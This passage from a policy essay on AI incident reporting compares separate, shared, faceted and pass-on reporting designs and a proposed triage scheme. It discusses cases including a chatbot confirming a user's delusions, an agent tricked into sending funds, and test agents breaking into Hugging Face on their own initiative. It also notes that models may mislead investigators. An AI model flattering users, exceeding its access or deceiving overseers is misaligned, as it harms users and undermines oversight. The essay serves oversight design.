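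That is hard to reconcile with the institute's original purpose. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* says that when the institute launched in November 2023, it was meant to explore all risks, including social harms. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so the government had not limited the subject to attackers.

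Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) acknowledged that a name change can be only a name change, but described this one as a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Khlaaf, by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that the renamed institute might examine the risks of using AI in defence, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to such systems being approved before they were ready.

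The institute's later work does not suggest that it abandoned behaviour harms. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes experiments with nearly 100,000 people by Gausen's team at the renamed institute. About 77,000 took part in a study of persuasion and 16,000 in games that tested deception. Another 3,500 talked to AI systems for a month, and the researchers varied how strongly each system encouraged a relationship with its user. People came to want the AI's company more while enjoying it less, and emotional conversations brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. These effects are much closer to Brooks's case than to a cyberattack.

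The AI Security Institute has also funded research at Trinity College Dublin on AI companions and emotional dependence. Its website lists work on human influence from September 2024, before the renaming, and a September 2025 study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. So at least one social harm, misinformation, stayed on its agenda.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than some made in 2025. The government openly removed bias from the institute's priorities, but the institute continued to study manipulation and dependence, even though its name suggests a focus on hacking. These examples can't show whether such work received a smaller share of the institute's budget than before, because that would require spending figures from both periods.

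## How could one reporting scheme handle both?

Reporting schemes can deal with behaviour harms and security incidents in at least four ways:

- separate systems for attacks and for other harms, each with its own form and staff
- one common form, with extra security questions for cases that may involve an attack
- independent facets, which record cause, intent and harm as separate answers
- double filing, in which whoever receives a case has a duty to pass it on if it may also concern somebody else.

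In their OECD post, McGregor and Grosse wrote that the OECD could either explicitly exclude security incidents from its framework or add questions that reporters must answer only for those incidents. They thought the extra questions would suit a framework designed to be flexible. They would also accept a system that flags security incidents and handles them in a parallel process, as long as the records stay compatible.

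### Separate systems

NIST's two planned workstreams come closest to separate systems. One covers attacks on AI, and the other, on misuse and malfunction, covers harm caused by AI's use or failure. NIST lists sycophancy that encourages delusions as a malfunction, so a case like Allan Brooks's would clearly belong in the second. The Hugging Face break-in has no clear place. It counts as misuse and malfunction because OpenAI's agents caused the harm, but NIST plans to update its advice on cybersecurity response in the first workstream, so OpenAI's staff would have needed both.

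At a NIST workshop, McGregor gave a practical reason for keeping the two kinds of record separate. Companies readily work together on security weaknesses because this makes their products more secure. Records of malfunctions also help them improve their products, but can become evidence in a product liability case. If one system held both, lawyers might advise companies to share less of everything. McGregor instead suggests many databases, run by different organisations for different purposes, that all share their data.

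### One form with a security extension

ETSI, a European standards body, is building something like the extension that McGregor and Grosse suggested. Its *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) is the first of three planned parts. While preparing it, the ETSI committee found a "basic bifurcation" between the information needed for AI safety and for AI security. The framework sets up a shared directory, and anyone can host a copy of it. Each entry gives the type, name, address and contact details of a resource, such as an incident database.

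ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026) sets out the form for the incidents themselves. It has 30 fields, which largely follow the OECD's framework, and only eight are compulsory. For example, a reporter must give the type of harm but can leave out the name of the AI product. No field specifically covers an attacker or a vulnerability. Such fields presumably belong in the third part, the "Security Container", but in June 2026 the committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, showed only the first two parts.

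Some options on the common form combine kinds of incident that a security team has to separate. One option for the AI system's role is "overreliance and intentional misuse", so Brooks's delusion and the face-swap fraud could get the same label. An optional field on intent covers incidents linked to an AI system in "an unintended or wrongful way", which fits both accidents and crimes.

Another optional field is for the steps that reproduce the incident. Publishing them could help developers test for flattery, but in the case of the AIXBT theft it could help someone repeat it. The directory can list who may use a database's collection, but the form has no field for marking a single answer as confidential.

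The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on a similar standard at the OECD's request. Garris, who edits the standard, reports in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the draft had 36 data elements in May 2026 and was at the first of five stages, with a target date of October 2027. Garris presents the standard as a complement to CVE, MITRE ATLAS and other schemes, including medical-device reporting in the US and the EU. An incident report could then describe the AI system and the harm, and refer to a CVE record for the vulnerability.

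ETSI and ISO both started from the OECD's 29 fields, but ISO's draft counts near misses as incidents, while ETSI follows the OECD in calling them hazards. Two databases could therefore record Fu's failed attempts differently even if each followed an international standard.

### Separate answers for cause, intent and harm

Facets are already familiar to security specialists. ETSI's *A security event classification model and taxonomy* (2015) separates who caused an event and why from what happened. Its causes include accidents, errors and carelessness as well as malicious acts, and its events include unauthorised access. An analyst could use it to record the Hugging Face break-in as unauthorised access without claiming that anyone acted maliciously.

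In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues proposed an AI incident reporting template that also allows several answers. Reporters first describe what the system did, without explaining why. They then tick every factor that may have contributed, such as the data, the model, the user's behaviour or gaps in company policy. They mark dates and numbers of victims as known, estimated or unknown. The first report gets an identifier so that the reporter can add to it later, and detailed technical analysis can wait.

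Brooks could have completed most of this template. He could have ticked psychological harm, estimated the start date and left the model's architecture blank. But the template requires the model's version, which users often can't see. It also defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning, and a chatbot that flatters people because of its training may have been functioning normally all along.

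The template is less suitable for attacks. Its list of contributing factors has no entry for an attacker, so the AIXBT theft might end up under "external factors", and its list of harms has no entry for unauthorised access. Both entries would be easy to add. But somebody also has to decide where reports go, so that they reach people who can act on them. ISO's draft explicitly leaves open who must report, when and to whom.

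### Who files and who receives

Those decisions are the subject of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Wei and Heim list seven things that the designers of a reporting system have to settle:

- its policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- which types of incident it covers
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
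- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report.

One study compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and set out seven points that designers of a reporting scheme have to settle. It excluded incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, but designers would have to settle the same points for those.

Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies accountable. A company that expects a fine for admitting a fault has a good reason to stay silent. Wei and Heim suggest that achieving both may take two systems, such as a voluntary one in which companies share information and one in which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

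Several reporting systems can work if information moves between them. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Duplicates are therefore worth linking rather than deleting. For example, linked reports from Hugging Face and OpenAI would have given investigators more information than either report alone.

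### How aviation passes a case on

Aviation has separate rules for accidents and attacks, with a duty that connects them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, covers accident investigation in Annex 13 to the convention that governs international flight. ICAO's *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) covers "acts of unlawful interference", such as hijacking and sabotage. ICAO also has a separate reporting page for these acts, *Reporting of Acts of Unlawful Interference*.

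Standard 5.11 of Annex 13 connects accident investigation with security. An investigator who learns or suspects that unlawful interference was involved must immediately take steps to inform the security authorities of the states concerned. According to ICAO training slides, the investigator doesn't have to be certain, and the interference need not have caused the accident. South Africa's *Civil Aviation Regulations, 2011* require the investigator to tell the police as well.

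Under a rule like this, a behaviour team that received the AIXBT case would have alerted security staff before anyone had settled whether the attacker used the dashboard or social media. The team could have kept examining why the agent sent the money, because standard 5.11 requires investigators to inform the security authorities but not to give up the case.

Standard 5.11 places a duty on accident investigators. AI incident reporting also needs a duty in the other direction, requiring security staff to notify people who study model behaviour. In early July 2026, such a duty might have brought in someone who understood why the OpenAI agents' message board was important.

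AI laws contain only parts of such a duty. Under New York's RAISE Act, the office that receives reports may send them to other government bodies "at its discretion", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by ETSI, requires national authorities to notify the European Commission of every serious incident, and to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights when an incident breaches those rights. The article has no similar requirement to inform cybersecurity authorities.

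### Independent investigators and smaller models

Aviation's rule also depends on an independent investigator. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation, explains that each state must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The state must also protect the evidence. METR, by contrast, could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI allowed it to.

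GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses. It would extend reporting duties to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use, which could have covered the agents' unauthorised internet access in May. Its other recommendations include:

- rules on what data developers must preserve
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it
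- trials of "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports
- plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry them out
- sharing the lessons across the industry.

Better tracing could have told Hugging Face sooner whose agents had attacked it.

GovAI's proposals concern frontier developers. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that laws based on the computing power used in training will miss many dangerous agents. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from device to device. A scheme that relies on developers' reports would probably miss an attack like this.

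Matias and Zhang would judge an agent's risk by its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, and would collect reports from everyone who supplies or uses the agent. The EU AI Act requires some of this reporting for high-risk systems. As ETSI quotes the Act, an organisation that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident must first tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

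### The four designs compared

| Design | Closest example | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | NIST's two workstreams | Each team keeps the questions and secrecy it needs | A break-in by agents belongs in both |
| Common form with a security extension | ETSI's three planned parts | A witness has only one form to find | Somebody must suspect an attack before asking the extra questions |
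| Independent facets | Sidhu and colleagues' contributing factors | One record can show several causes | A good description doesn't tell anyone to act |
| Double filing with a duty to pass a case on | ICAO's rule for accident investigators | A report can start in the wrong place and still reach the right people | Recipients get more alerts, some of them unfounded |

The designs are compatible because separate systems can add a duty to pass cases on without merging, and staff can use facets to decide consistently who should receive each case. This combination looks more promising than a single database, mainly because safety and security teams could keep their own methods.

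### A triage procedure

The following procedure illustrates how the proposals could fit together. Nobody has tested it.

1. The recipient gives the report a number, makes sure that someone saves the logs, and asks the reporter what happened, when, to whom and with which product. If anyone is in danger, getting help comes first.
2. Trained staff answer four questions with "yes", "suspected", "no" or "unknown".
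3. They pass the case on for every "yes" or "suspected", without waiting for the other answers.
4. They publish what people need to protect themselves, and hold back only what would help an attacker or expose someone's private life.
5. They review each "unknown" by a fixed date, and keep the old answer when they change it.

| Question | Who hears of a "yes" or "suspected" | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
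| Harm: did anyone suffer harm or come close to it? | The people affected, the developer, and the authority responsible for that kind of harm | A warning, at once |
| Attacker: did a person deliberately cause or attempt the harm? | The operator's security team and the police | The danger at once, the method after a fix or on a fixed date |
| Unauthorised access: did a person or an AI system get into a system, account or data without permission? | The owner of each system, the vendor of any vulnerable product, and the data protection authority if personal data is involved | The same as for an attacker |
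| Model initiative: did the AI system take a harmful step that nobody had asked for? | The developer's model behaviour team, the AI regulator and, in serious cases, independent investigators | The behaviour and, once someone has measured it, its frequency |

Without the fixed date, the method of exploiting a weakness that has no complete fix could stay secret indefinitely.

### The four cases

| Case | Harm | Attacker | Unauthorised access | Model initiative |
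|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AIXBT | Yes | Yes | Suspected | No |
| Face-swap fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. Brooks asked ChatGPT for reality checks and it gave him false reassurance, which nobody had requested. A developer could reply that the chatbot was only answering its user. Staff who found this argument persuasive could choose "suspected", and the case would still go to the model behaviour team.

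For AIXBT, the answer on unauthorised access is "suspected" because the agent's maintainer and The Block's reporter disagree about what happened. If the attacker only wrote persuasive posts on social media, there may have been no unauthorised access. Both accounts involve an attacker, so the answer to that question is "yes" and the security team would hear of the theft either way.

The Hugging Face answers also depend on who gives them and when. On 16 July, Hugging Face would have had to answer "unknown" for the attacker because it couldn't tell whether a person had directed the agents. OpenAI could answer "no" once it had connected the break-in to its own test. Sidhu and colleagues' identifier links the reports in a series, but here two companies would have filed separately, so the recipient would also need to recognise that both reports were about the same event.

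| Case | Recipients | Publish at once | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion | Brooks, OpenAI's model behaviour team, a health or consumer authority, the AI regulator | A warning that a chatbot may confirm false beliefs in long conversations | The transcript, unless Brooks agrees |
| AIXBT | The agent's maintainer and its security staff, the wallet's owner, the police | Notice of the theft and of the closed dashboard | The prompts, until someone has checked whether they work on other agents |
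| Face-swap fraud | The payment platform, the 23 account holders, the software's developer, the police, the data protection authority | Advice to check passwords and linked phone numbers | How Fu made the videos, until the platform fixes its login |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, the other services whose accounts the agents used, the vendor of the package service, OpenAI's model behaviour team, the AI regulator, independent investigators | Advice to replace access tokens | Details of flaws that vendors have not yet repaired |

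AIXBT and the face-swap fraud get almost the same answers, although an attacker tricked or took over an AI agent in the AIXBT case and used an AI tool against people in the fraud. To distinguish such cases, staff would have to record whether each AI system was the target or the tool. Sidhu and colleagues' template already has a separate entry for each system, so this would need only one more field.

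### Reporting burden

Security questions would be a waste of time for many reporters. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. That leaves about eight that did. If a security form had 12 questions, requiring it for every incident would produce:

169 × 12 = 2,028 answers

Requiring it only for the eight attacks would produce 96. The analysis covers incidents from 1988 to 2021, and attacks may well make up a larger share now. Even if half of all incidents involved an attacker, requiring it only for those would still halve the work.

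The people who receive reports also have limited time. Sidhu and colleagues warn that broader reporting duties add to authorities' work, especially if someone has to read each report. Aviation accidents are rare enough for an investigator to alert security authorities on suspicion alone, but a popular chatbot could generate thousands of reports a week. Staff would have to group reports of the same fault, triage each group once and count new cases. They would still need to read a sample, because an attack could look like another case of a familiar malfunction.

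### Unknown causes

Staff need to be able to tell "suspected" from "unknown", so "suspected" should require some evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar place. If "unknown" had the same effect as "suspected", nearly every first report would go to everyone. If it had no effect, a company could choose it and do nothing. As a compromise, "unknown" could require the company to save the logs and set a review date, but this works only if someone outside the company can check that the review took place.

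The question about model initiative is the hardest to answer. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own account. Logs from other systems, such as the payment network or the victim's servers, are better evidence.

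### Gaming by companies

Asking about harm and attackers separately gives a company less to gain from blaming an attacker, because the harm stays on record and the people affected still get a warning. A company could still claim to suspect an attacker to keep embarrassing details secret. The publication rule limits this, since it keeps only the method secret, and only until a fixed date.

A company could also deny that its model acted on its own initiative, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. Reports from victims, users and employees would help, because the body receiving them could compare them with the company's report. CSET has proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, which would provide more than one account of some incidents.

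Safe harbour could make companies more honest, but it could also let them avoid responsibility by confessing early. In line with Wei and Heim's two systems, a scheme could protect information that companies volunteer for learning while letting regulators act on evidence from other sources. Matias and Zhang say that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

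### Comparability over time

Because several answers can be "yes", they can't be added up to give a number of incidents. Counting "suspected" as "yes", the four cases produce:

4 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 11 positive answers

A database that published these as categories in a pie chart would seem to contain 11 incidents. It should publish the number of events separately and show the percentage of events with each answer.

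Rising totals can also mislead if more people are using the technology. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile even as companies deploy them more widely. If reports of a chatbot harm doubled while use tripled, the rate would fall by a third. To calculate this rate, the database would need usage figures, which for chatbots usually come from the developer.

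Adding a new question later would leave the existing counts intact, but analysts would have to treat a blank in an older record as "not asked". Nobody reporting an incident in 2018, for example, had to state whether an AI agent had broken into a system on its own initiative. If a database converted those blanks to "no", the number of incidents involving model initiative would appear to jump on the day it added the question.
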